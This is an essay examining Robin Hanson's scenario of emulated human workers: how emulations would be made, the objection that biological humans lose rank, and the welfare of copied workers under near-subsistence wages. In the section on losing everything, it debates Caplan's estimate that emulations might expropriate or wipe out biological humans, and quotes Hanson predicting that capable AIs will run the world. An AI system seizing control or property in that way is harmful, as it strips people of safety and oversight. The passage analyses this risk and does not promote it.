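# The status of emulated humans and the welfare of emulated workers

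## Emulated humans, moral status, social status and welfare

An emulated human, or emulation for short, is a person whose mind runs as software modelled on a scanned human brain. Nobody has made one yet, but economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have written about the prospect. Because software is easy to copy, an employer who could run one skilled engineer could run a million copies of her. Critics of a society with such a workforce object that biological humans, meaning people with living bodies and brains, would lose their place at the top of society, and that the emulated workers would live badly. It helps to distinguish how much a being matters morally, how highly others regard it, what legal rights it has and how well its life goes before judging whether these are one objection or two.

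### Scan, model, run

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers would make an emulation. The scan takes place after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

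*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists information that a connectome lacks, including the exact strength of each connection, the delay before a signal arrives and the electrical character of each cell. Modellers give every neuron an equation and must fill in these missing values from recordings of living brains, chemical markers in the tissue or guesswork. A computer then runs the model by stepping all the equations forward together. Signals from a simulated or robotic body feed into the model, and the model's output moves that body.

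Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves as the original did for the same reasons. They call a model that matches only the outward behaviour a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. The debate about emulated workers concerns emulations in this sense, not convincing imitations.

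Human brain emulation is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete connectomes only for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. A team at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024, but at 1/120 of natural speed and with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the project lead of the 2025 report. The essay also extrapolates a cost of about a hundred billion dollars for the first human connectome. The startup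 Eon Systems announced in 2026 that it had joined a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But Mineault, reviewing later fly demonstrations in September 2026, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades away.

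Most present models also keep the strengths of their connections fixed, so they could not form new memories or learn a job. The emulated humans discussed in philosophy and economics, by contrast, can talk, remember their childhoods, learn and hold jobs. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) suppose that such an individual would have sensations and a sense of identity and might have a claim to human rights. They acknowledge continuing disputes over whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

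### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the most detailed account of a society of emulated workers in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He assumes that emulations have become cheap to make and applies standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences to work out what would follow. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. When he has to choose a number, he picks the most likely value or one simple enough to analyse further.

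Nearly everything else about emulated workers follows from the fact that they can be copied. An operator with blank hardware can duplicate an emulation, and the copy starts with all the original's memories and habits, then diverges from it. An employer can therefore pay to train one worker and run as many copies as it has machines for.

An emulation's speed is adjustable, and the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed. Emulations in the scenario run at many speeds, but typically about 1,000 times faster than a biological human. At that speed, an emulation experiences a year in just under nine hours and a century of working life in about five weeks. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, or one to two thousand years at the typical emulation's pace.

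Wages then fall close to the cost of running a worker. Suppose an hour of an emulated accountant's time costs one dollar in hardware and sells for twenty. Anyone with spare hardware can profit by running more accountants, until an hour of their time sells for little more than a dollar. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. He compares this to the near-subsistence incomes of most humans before industry, except that emulated workers need processors, energy and cooling instead of food.

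Employers who can copy any worker will copy the best ones. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that most emulations would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". According to his book summary, most wages would go to the thousand most productive groups of copies, each descended from one original person. On either figure, most of an enormous workforce would come from about a thousand people or fewer.

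Many of these copies are short-lived, and Hanson calls them "spurs." An emulation copies itself at the start of the working day, and the copy does one task and then ends or retires. Many such tasks would take a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds of clock time at the typical speed. Spurs cut employers' costs by a factor of two or three, but employers lose whatever the worker would have learned from the job. Spurs do most of the work in the scenario. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as a part of their own life that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Emulations that continue for longer eventually grow too inflexible to compete and retire to a slower speed, which costs very little to run.

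Biological humans also all retire quickly. Emulations do almost any job better and for less money, so humans cannot earn wages and must live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the amount they own grows fast, in an economy that might double every few weeks. Hanson says humans are *collectively* rich, but a person with no investments, no insurance and nobody willing to share could still starve.

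All this assumes that emulation will be the first cheap form of human-level artificial intelligence. Hanson called the scenario likely if that assumption held, though he told MIT IDE, "I'm not advocating for this world." He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks wrong. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that human-level AI will almost certainly come first. It also estimates, from calculations its author made with an AI model's help, that one emulation running at ordinary human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of today's high-end AI chips, which would be far from cheap. Hanson has a bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett on which will come first. The 71 forecasters who answered Barnett's question on the site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*,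 give Hanson a 3 percent chance.

A reader can accept those odds and still find the scenario useful, because the objections to it concern what, if anything, would be wrong if people like these existed and worked on these terms. Hanson also considers variations, such as laws that restrict copying and a much larger number of originals, and some objections to his main case may not apply to them.

### Four things to keep apart

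A being's *moral status* is what it is owed for its own sake, and how strongly, regardless of what others think of it. Torturing a child wrongs the child, even in a country where everyone approves, whereas smashing a piano may wrong its owner but not the piano.

*Social status*, or rank, is the esteem, deference and position that others actually give a person or group. A post on Hanson's blog, *Status and social skill bias*, lists looks, money, fame, family, connections, credentials, charisma and wit among the ingredients of status. Rank is partly relative, so a person can lose it without changing when someone more impressive arrives.

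*Legal standing* is the set of rights, duties and votes that the law gives a being. Laws can be wrong about moral status. For example, women did not matter less when countries denied them the vote.

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A *life worth living* is one with welfare above zero, meaning that it is better for the person than a life with nothing good or bad in it. A person's life can go much worse than their neighbours' lives and still have welfare well above zero.

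Social status, welfare and legal standing can vary separately. Consider a refuse collector whose neighbours look down on his job and do not invite him to things, but who likes the work, sleeps well and has a family he adores. A retired judge on the same street is lonely and in pain most days, though everybody greets the judge with respect. The collector has low social status and high welfare, and the judge has the reverse. Both can vote, sue and own a house, and hardly anyone would say that the judge's pain matters more than the collector's would. A second collector differs from the first only in legal standing, because he holds a foreign passport and cannot vote in national elections.

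The pets on this street illustrate differences in moral status better than the human residents do, because most people now believe that all the residents have equal moral status. One family owns a dog and a goldfish. Both are legally property, the children love both, and each is thriving for its species. Many people would still say that the dog is owed more for its own sake. Anyone who thinks the goldfish is owed just as much disagrees with them about moral status, since the two animals are alike in the other respects.

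The same distinctions apply to the people in Hanson's scenario. His biological humans grow rich yet become "objects of em gratitude, but not respect", so their social status falls while their material welfare rises. He expects faster emulations to rank higher than slower ones, and differences in speed to become class divisions. An emulated worker might therefore rank below an emulated manager, whether or not the worker also ranks below biological humans. A worker whom everybody treats as a mere program would have low social status but might still have the same moral status as any other person, in which case everybody would be wrong about what the worker is owed.

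### The three objections

The *rank objection* is that emulations would lower the social status of biological humans. It does not address whether emulations themselves would live well. After giving about sixty talks on his book, Hanson reported that he mostly heard this objection.

The *welfare objection* is that emulated workers would have a poor quality of life. It concerns how well their lives go for them, regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

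The *subordination objection* is that others would keep emulated workers in a lower position than their own. This objection also concerns the workers, but it is about their rank and legal standing, so evidence that they were happy would not answer it.

None of these three statements is about moral status. Whether emulated humans would matter less morally than biological humans is a separate question, and so is whether people would treat them as if they did. These last two questions could have different answers.

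## The objection that biological humans would lose rank

Audiences at Robin Hanson's talks often compared his scenario with one in which software not modelled on anyone's brain takes over nearly all jobs first. In the blog post *Rating Ems vs AI*, Hanson writes that most people who made this comparison preferred the other scenario. Some told him that emulated people would live worse than people do today, but Hanson writes that "honestly I mostly hear about humans losing status".

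This is one speaker's impression of about sixty talks. Hanson does not say that he polled his listeners or counted their answers, and people who speak up at a talk may not be typical of the audience. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from ten years after the book, he gave other reasons for the dislike, saying that the scenario was not people's idea of a utopia and that its abundant capitalism bothered many of them. People do make the rank objection, but nobody knows how many of the scenario's critics hold it.

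### Hanson's explanation

Hanson begins with how people sort others into "us" and "them". Biological humans and emulations could both count as descendants of people alive today, but he thinks his listeners identify with the biological ones and see emulations as outsiders. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a June 2016 review of the book on the site Econlib that he and, he believed, almost everyone else thought of their descendants as the biological humans.

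Emulations would beat biological humans at the things people have always used to rank one another. An emulated barrister would beat a biological one in court, and an emulated comedian would get bigger laughs. The emulations could then act superior, and Hanson imagines them laughing at biological humans. A crane can lift far more than any weightlifter, but no weightlifter feels that it looks down on him. Hanson suggests that other advanced machines could likewise be too alien to tempt people into comparing themselves with them.

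He thinks the material losses would be similar whichever technology came first. Biological humans would face the same forced retirement, with no assurance of long-run stability. An experiment on Hanson's explanation should therefore hold these losses constant and vary how closely the rival resembles a person. (Whether people who prefer other AI are in fact protecting their status is a further question.)

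Emulations might also surpass biological humans without acting superior. Caplan argued in his review that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who were content to serve. Such workers would be unlikely to laugh at anyone, but biological humans would still lose rank to them.

### Esteem, role, control and safety

Hanson says his listeners lament that biological humans would no longer be the "top dog in-charge center-of-attention". That phrase combines rank, control and attention, which a person could lose separately.

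Suppose a biological surgeon retires when emulated surgeons arrive. She loses *esteem* if her friends stop admiring her skill and admire the emulated surgeons' skill instead. She loses a *central role* if medicine advances without her, even if everyone still speaks of her warmly. She loses *control* if emulations make the decisions that shape her city and she cannot change them. She loses *safety* if she could not stop someone from taking her savings or her life.

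People today have some of these without the others. A constitutional monarch has great esteem and little control. An unknown investor may control a large company. A pensioner in a stable country may be safe even though no important decision depends on her. Someone who fears all four losses in Hanson's scenario has a much more serious complaint than someone who only minds being outshone. One loss can also lead to another, since a despised group may find it harder to get a hearing when it needs protection.

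Researchers studying AI at work have begun to make similar distinctions. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats fear of losing status or position as one of four dimensions of threat, separate from the feeling that AI is changing the work itself. An employee could expect to keep her job and still worry that roles like hers will become less valued.

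*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in several countries, compared workers by what they wanted from work. Workers with a transactional attitude were the most anxious about AI overall. Those driven by status worried a lot that AI would take their own jobs, but worried less about its effects on society. This fits the idea that concern for rank is about one's own position, not about where society is heading. But the evidence is indirect, because losing a job also means losing income, and workers driven by community showed the same heightened concern about their own jobs.

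### Owners who do not build the cars

Caplan thinks the complaint about losing a central role is confused. He asks readers to suppose that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argues that nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company or sat on a board, because they would be extremely rich and ultimately in charge. Biological humans in Hanson's scenario would start in the same position. Caplan says emulations would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

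Hanson answered that he had borrowed the language of domination from his audiences. Many of them complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that biological humans could for a while own most of the emulations' world and decide how to spend its spare resources. Caplan called such concerns silly and asked whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they do not personally assemble cars.

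Caplan is right that doing no work need not be demeaning. Landed aristocrats did little work for centuries and ranked above almost everyone who worked. Money also contributes to status, and biological humans would have plenty of it.

But the comparison with shareholders leaves out differences in ability. A General Motors shareholder may be a better investor, a funnier dinner guest or a better tennis player than the assembly workers, and nobody thinks the workers are a more capable kind of being. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation could outdo the owner at nearly any skill she chose to take pride in, so she would lose much of the rank that comes with ability, though she would keep the rank that comes with money.

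The comparison also assumes that owners stay in charge. When a reader commented on Caplan's review that biological humans would control the emulations, Hanson replied that control is not always easy and pointed to how little stockholders have over public firms today. Speed would make this worse, because managers running at the scenario's typical speed would experience a thousand years without supervision between annual shareholder votes. In the later interview, speaking of AI in general, Hanson called it "a pretty robust prediction" that more capable AIs would come to run the world, with everyone else at their mercy.

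So listeners who still complain after hearing about the wealth may not care only about esteem. Some may mind losing a central role, as Hanson reports. Others may have noticed the words "for a while" and doubt that owners who understand so little of the economy would stay owners for long.

Caplan raises a better point against the objection when he complains that the book hardly discusses biological humans and asks how their status games would change once they were all rich and at leisure. They might go on ranking one another by their gardens, children and golf, and pay little attention to what happened in the emulations' cities. Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the era. If so, much of their social life might carry on as before, including who ranks highest among them.

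### The chance of losing everything

Caplan himself shows that safety is separate from rank. Hanson had suggested that emulations might treat biological humans as working people treat retirees today. Working people do not kill retirees and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Emulations who shared those systems with biological humans and stayed friends with them might hold back for the same reasons.

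Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Suppose that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating biological humans. The chance that 100 generations in a row all leave them alone is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent, so the chance that at least one expropriates them is about 39 percent. Caplan gives a figure of around 40 percent per human year, which implies about 100 generations in that year.

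The risk depends heavily on the inputs. At the typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, so Caplan's original 0.5 percent chance per generation produces a risk of about 18 percent for the year. If the chance per generation is 0.1 percent, the risk over 100 generations is about 10 percent. If the era lasts two calendar years with 100 generations in each, the original 0.5 percent produces a risk of 63 percent.

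The calculation also assumes that every generation carries the same independent risk, which may overstate or understate the total. If good, stable property law is what protects biological humans, a hundred generations under it may add little risk beyond the first few. But the personal ties that Hanson mentions would weaken as fewer emulations remembered having a biological body, so later generations might be more dangerous than earlier ones.

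Hanson said that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered. He had called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", which is not the same as telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan replied that Hanson's argument made it likely that emulations would wipe out biological humans one year into the era. On Caplan's numbers, the risk after one year is 40 percent, which is terrible but less than even, and it passes one half during the second year. Caplan himself does not believe that any of this would happen, because he expects employers to select emulations for docility.

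The arithmetic doesn't depend on what emulations think of biological humans. Emulations might admire their biological ancestors and seize their land anyway, as collectors have admired the art of peoples whom their countries conquered. Software with no human qualities might also seize the land. A reader could therefore accept Caplan's view that idle owners have nothing to be ashamed of and still think the scenario far too dangerous for those owners.

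### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

If Hanson's explanation is right, a human-like rival will hurt people's sense of their own worth more than a machine will. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested something close to this in a 2019 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, using eleven scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 people from Europe and North America.

Participants imagined a company that was about to replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67 percent of those who imagined watching from outside would rather see humans take the jobs. When participants imagined that they worked at the company, only 40 percent preferred a human replacement, and a clear majority preferred robots. A later study found the same reversal when it asked how sad, angry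 or frustrated people would feel.

Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) attributes the finding to social comparison: people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing to a machine hurts their self-worth less. The same participants considered machines a greater threat to their future in the workforce. Boston University's summary of the research, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), adds that the threat to self-worth consistently outweighed the worry about future income. People who had recently lost their jobs showed these effects too.

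This supports the part of Hanson's explanation about comparison. An emulated engineer who gets someone's job has a childhood, a degree and a reputation, which makes her more like a new colleague than a robot arm. The studies also show that a replacement can hurt people's esteem less and still worry them more about the future. People who would rather lose their jobs to robots thought robots were the greater long-term threat to their livelihoods.

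However, the human replacement in these scenarios was an ordinary worker, not a member of an outside group. Participants found it painful to lose to one of "us". If biological humans saw emulations as wholly foreign, they might compare themselves with emulations less and mind losing less. Hanson's explanation works only if emulations are similar enough to invite comparison and different enough to resent. Human groups often see each other this way, as supporters of two football clubs in the same city do, but the job studies do not test this combination.

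Participants also felt less threatened when the employee who replaced them relied on technological abilities such as artificial intelligence, perhaps because they could give the technology some of the credit. Losing to an emulation might hurt less for the same reason, since a biological human could say that anyone running a thousand times faster would win. That excuse would work less well for a biological engineer who learns that employers chose the emulation because its original was a better engineer than he is.

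### Machines that resemble people

Other experiments concern humanity's place as a group rather than one worker's pride. People like their groups to be distinct from others and feel discomfort when another group becomes too similar. Psychologists call this discomfort a *threat to distinctiveness*. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten asked whether robots could provoke it.

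In the first study, 182 people completed an online questionnaire about one kind of robot, which they saw in photographs. Some saw mechanical robots, such as a snake-like machine, while others saw humanoids with visible metal parts or androids built to look exactly like people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence. The average score for damage to humans was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between androids and mechanical robots was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for this kind of study. But all the averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole disagreed that the robots would do damage, even when they saw androids.

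The second study showed all the robots to 51 psychology students, 49 of them women. The average for androids was 4.16, against 2.78 for mechanical robots. The students also said androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines far more than the other robots did, and this blurring statistically accounted for part of the damage they expected.

These results suggest that resemblance alone can make people feel that humanity has something to lose, even when nobody has lost a contest. They are weaker evidence about rank, because the damage score mixed esteem with control and safety. It combined four statements, including that the robot could easily be used for evil and that it would soon control humans, although Ferrari and colleagues say the pattern was similar for each statement. All the participants were Italian, and they looked at photographs. People who meet an android may react differently.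 In an earlier study that Ferrari and colleagues cite, 24 people interacted with one, and 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feelings.

Participants in the first study rated how far each robot seemed able to feel fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Androids scored higher than other robots, but their human appearance, not these ratings, explained why they seemed more threatening. This does not mean that an emulation, which would resemble a person mainly in its mind and might have no body, would seem unthreatening. Even the androids scored only 2.39 out of 7 for these feelings, so very few participants believed that they were looking at something with a mind, and the study cannot show how people would react to a machine that they believed had a human one.

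Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested something closer to the contest that Hanson describes. They showed participants a video of either an android or a more mechanical-looking humanoid, and told some of them that the robot could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. Among those told this, people who watched the android found robots significantly more threatening than people who watched the humanoid. Among participants told nothing about the robot's abilities, there was no significant difference between android and humanoid viewers.

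Hanson's explanation predicts this pattern, since human likeness made a superior performer more threatening. Appearance alone made no clear difference, which differs from what Ferrari and colleagues found. The two teams used different robots, materials and questions, so it is uncertain how much looking human matters when the machine does not also outperform people. Emulated workers would have both human likeness and superior ability, so the combination is what matters in their case.

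People also have ways to protect their sense of being special. Ferrari and colleagues mention the suggestion that once robots can play chess, people stop thinking of chess as a typically human skill. Xu (2025) describes a similar proposal that people who see a lot of agency (the capacity to plan and act) in robots may play down its importance to being human, and so keep humanity distinct. Biological humans who lost to emulations at work could likewise decide that work had never been what mattered. It would be harder to find a human trait that emulations lacked, because an emulation would have its original's sense of humour, affections and memories. A living body would be an obvious candidate.

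### Who counts as "us"

Hanson's explanation also assumes that people would draw the line between biological humans and emulations. *Could A Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) gives some reason to expect this. Its six studies, with a total of 3,312 participants, supported the hypothesis that thinking about robot workers makes differences of race and religion seem less important and strengthens the feeling that all humans belong together. In a newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray compare this effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth unite against an alien attack.

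An emulated workforce might similarly unite biological humans, with emulations in the role of the aliens, but automation does not always bring people together. The Institute for the Future of Work, summarising the same research, notes that countries with the fastest automation have high levels of prejudice towards outsiders. The researchers' explanation is that when jobs disappear gradually and for no visible reason, workers blame competition from other people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes how this can strain relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Solidarity is more likely when workers can picture a robot taking a particular person's job. Emulated workers would have names and faces, so biological humans would know who had replaced them.

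Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, found that people who felt threatened by robots became more anxious about the fate of their group and less willing to help others. In an experiment with 400 participants, they became less willing to help outsiders but not members of their own group. In another, with 161 participants, those who felt threatened did less when given the chance to write letters of encouragement to people who needed help. These findings do not directly contradict those of Jackson and colleagues, who studied prejudice and a sense of common humanity, because a person may feel closer to humanity in general and still be less inclined to help a stranger.

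Both sets of findings concern how people treat other biological humans when robots threaten them. Neither shows where people would place an emulation. In their commentary, Jackson and colleagues write that dividing "us" from "them" may be universal, but who belongs to each side is much more flexible. A woman whose father has become an emulation may keep calling him every Sunday. She would see him as family, unlike the biological stranger across the road.

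### From robots to emulated people

None of these experiments involved emulations, and some differences between robots and emulations would probably make the loss of rank feel worse. On a video call, an emulation could look and sound exactly like a person, without the stiffness of present androids. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, people who claim to belong to a group without meeting the conditions for membership, and note that groups often treat impostors harshly. Androids don't claim to be people, but an emulation would remember growing up and going to school, and would insist that it was a person, which would continually irritate anyone who rejected the claim.

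Other differences would make the loss of rank less painful. The job studies asked people to imagine that their own employer was replacing its staff, while most other workers presumably kept their jobs. In Hanson's scenario, every biological human retires at about the same time, so nobody could judge a person's talent by whether they had a job. Hanson makes this argument about emulations, writing that because most of them would be poor, their poverty would not bring the pain of low status that it brings in a society where most people are rich. If he is right, the same should be true of unemployed biological humans, since most of their neighbours would be unemployed biological humans too. The argument addresses personal shame, but not the concern that humanity as a whole would no longer have much influence on what happens.

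A questionnaire about photographs records a first impression, and people may get used to what unsettles them at first. But biological humans would not have long to adjust if the whole era took a year or two. Some might come to feel proud of emulations, as parents do of a daughter who has become a better musician than they ever were. That pride depends on seeing emulations as one's own, and most people in Hanson's audiences apparently did not see them that way.

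## The objection that emulated workers would live badly

Some critics of Hanson's scenario worry about the workers, starting with their pay. If competition holds wages close to the cost of hardware and energy, an emulated worker spends nearly all she earns on her own running time, and she must keep paying for it during her time off. In *Book Review*, his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander writes that such wages might leave emulations with little or no leisure.

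Alexander also describes how an employer could avoid the need for sleep, which an emulation would probably inherit from the original brain. The employer lets an emulated surgeon sleep well for one night, saves a copy of her in that rested state, and starts each working day with a fresh copy. When she tires, she finishes her current operation, and the employer deletes her and starts another rested copy. Holidays could work similarly. One emulation spends every day on holiday, and each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. All of them remember a life of leisure, yet about 99.9 percent of the firm's emulations are at work at any moment. For retirement, thousands of copies could pool their savings, pick one of themselves at random to retire on the money, and let the rest disappear.

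Very few people would accept such terms, but an employer who can copy workers needs very few. To hire a million ordinary engineers, a firm must offer pay and hours that the last of them will accept, whereas a firm that can copy workers needs only one good engineer to agree. Her consent may be poor evidence of how her copies will fare. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's page about a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that the people readiest to agree would include egoists who do not identify with their copies. Such a person would wake up as one of the copies, still selfish and bound by a bad deal.

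### Poverty without hunger

Hanson denies that poverty of this kind means misery. In passages Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that emulated workers need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or hard physical labour. Automation would take over dull tasks and leave most jobs at least modestly challenging. Workers could have excellent entertainment in their time off and a comfortable retirement with no fixed end.

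Much of this is plausible. A virtual penthouse need not cost much more to run than a virtual cell, and emulations would not catch diseases like cholera. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson said that the workers' surroundings would look luxurious to people today. Another commenter replied that emulations who cared about luxury would lose their jobs to emulations who thought only about work. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Caplan doubts that employers would be so gentle when they could threaten workers with pain, but the objection does not depend on cruel employers, because competition alone would lead to long hours and early deletion.

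Hanson's argument that poverty brings little shame when nearly everyone shares it is weaker than it looks. Most emulations would be poor, but they would work for faster and richer managers and know about the biological humans. Alexander imagines those humans buying a single cheeseburger with money that could keep thousands of emulations in luxury for their whole lives.

Hanson makes a more careful argument in *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Jiro Ono, the subject of a documentary, was an 85-year-old sushi chef who preferred to work all day, every day of the year. Hanson had seen nobody call his life a tragic waste. He asks readers to imagine changing that life in steps. First, Jiro is not rich, though he has enough to eat and stays warm and healthy. Next, he makes plywood instead of sushi, with the same skill and fascination. Then everyone else in the trade becomes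 as good as he is, so he is only average. His hours at work would feel much the same throughout, except that he could no longer feel superior. Finally, the world is filled with trillions of copies of a few hundred people like him, working for near-subsistence wages. Hanson asks whether these lives would also be worth living.

The third step assumes that the man would stay just as fascinated by his work after losing his rank. In a separate Overcoming Bias discussion about whether workaholic lives are worth living, one reader asked whether workaholics work so hard to rise above other people, which would be hopeless for someone with billions of identical rivals. Employers might then prefer people who enjoyed work less but coped better with being nothing special. Another reader distinguished workaholics who enjoy their work from those who use it to cope with something else. Only the first kind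 supports Hanson's conclusion, but an employer who selects for output would get both. The last step also changes the length of a career as well as the number of people, since Jiro had seven decades to improve his sushi, while many emulated workers would last a day or less.

Hanson has never precisely estimated how good these lives would be. In the same discussion, a commenter reported his view that a workaholic's life is worth at least half as much as a typical one, and possibly more than a typical one. That judgement is about workaholics in general and isn't based on any measurement.

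### Average or zero

Hanson says that people who make the welfare objection must either care about something like the *average* quality of life or argue that emulated lives would fall below the minimum for a life worth living. He thinks that last claim is hard to show.

Suppose that ten billion biological humans each have a welfare of 60, for a total of 600 billion. A trillion emulations then join them, each with a welfare of 5, and the welfare of the original people doesn't change. The total rises to 5,600 billion, while the average falls from 60 to about 5.5. This is an enormous improvement if a world is judged by its total welfare, but a catastrophe if it is judged by the average. If each emulation has a welfare of −1 instead, the total falls to −400 billion, and the result is a catastrophe by either standard. The judgment based on total welfare therefore depends on a difference of six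 points in the welfare of each emulation, and nobody knows how to measure welfare that precisely.

Judging a world by its average welfare has strange consequences. If everyone else is at 60, a couple would make the world worse by having a child who would live happily at 59. If everyone is in agony at −50, adding people in slightly milder agony at −40 would be an improvement. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether it is good to create an emulation today depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Few people accept any of these conclusions, so Hanson has good reason to think an objector would rather not rely on averages.

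But judging a world by its total welfare is also hard to accept. Suppose that everyone in the mixed world, biological and emulated, had a welfare of 6. The total would rise to 6,060 billion, the average would rise too, and the inequality would be gone. If adding the emulations was an improvement, and this change was another, then about a trillion people at 6 make a better world than ten billion at 60. This is the kind of result that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, in which for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

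A commenter on Overcoming Bias avoided this conclusion by rejecting the first step, because adding the emulations lowers average welfare and makes the world less equal. He proposed that a society with new resources should spend at most half on creating people and the rest on improving existing lives. A rule that gives weight to both goals fits most people's instincts better than one based only on total or average welfare. He admitted that he chose the percentages by intuition.

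Hanson puts great weight on the total value of the future. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), Caplan asked him to rate possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations. He would lower the 5 to 4.9 if biological humans became extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled that extinction lowered the rating so little. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the total value of the future is huge.

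### Objecting without averages or misery

The dilemma omits several views on which creating a life worth living can still be regrettable. One of them sets a *critical level* of welfare above zero and counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds that level. If the critical level is 10, each emulation with a welfare of 5 makes the world worse by 5, and a trillion of them make it worse by 5 trillion. Someone who holds this view can object to creating the workers without caring about average welfare or claiming that the workers are miserable.

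This view has serious problems. Adding a billion people with bad lives at −1 would make the world worse by only 11 billion, because each of them falls 11 points short of the critical level. On this view, it would therefore be better to create a billion people who would have been better off never existing than a trillion who are glad to be alive. Someone must also choose the level, and at 4 the objection to these emulations disappears. The view also implies that an emulated worker who likes her life makes the world worse by existing.

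Others give priority to the worse off, counting a gain for more when it goes to someone with a worse life. The simplest version of this view favours creating poor emulated workers. Suppose that we add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that each extra point counts for less as a person's welfare rises. Adding a trillion emulations with a welfare of 5 then makes the total about thirty times as large, compared with about nine times without the weighting.

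Giving priority to the worse off does support sharing. Taking ten points from each biological human and dividing them among the emulations would raise each emulation by only a tenth of a point and leave total welfare unchanged. But when welfare is weighted toward the worse off, the emulations' gain would be more than three times the biological humans' loss. The case for sharing would be far stronger in practice, since the price of Alexander's cheeseburger could transform thousands of lives. Someone who appeals to this priority must accept very heavy taxes on biological humans and give up the idea that the emulations should never have existed.

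A worker can also complain that someone could have treated her better. Suppose an emulated accountant has a welfare of 5, and one day off a week would raise it to 12. She can object to her conditions without denying that her life is worth living, just as an underpaid cleaner can. Her employer may answer that competitors would ruin any firm that gave days off, but then she can direct her complaint to the lawmakers who could require every firm to give them.

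But such a law would make workers more expensive, so firms would run fewer of them. Suppose they ran 800 billion instead of a trillion. For the other 200 billion, the only alternative to a life at 5 was never existing, so nobody could have treated them better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The complaint still holds for the 800 billion who would have existed under the law and had better lives. If the only alternative to these conditions were a world with no emulated workers, the complaint would fail entirely.

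Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare should also support this law. A trillion workers with a welfare level of 5 have a total of 5,000 billion, while 800 billion workers at 12 have 9,600 billion. When lives are barely above zero, a modest improvement can double or triple their value, so running fewer workers in better conditions may easily produce more welfare. The dilemma therefore applies only to the choice between a future with these workers and a future without them, which is the comparison Hanson's audiences were making, and it does not justify the working conditions.

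### How people with little money rate their lives

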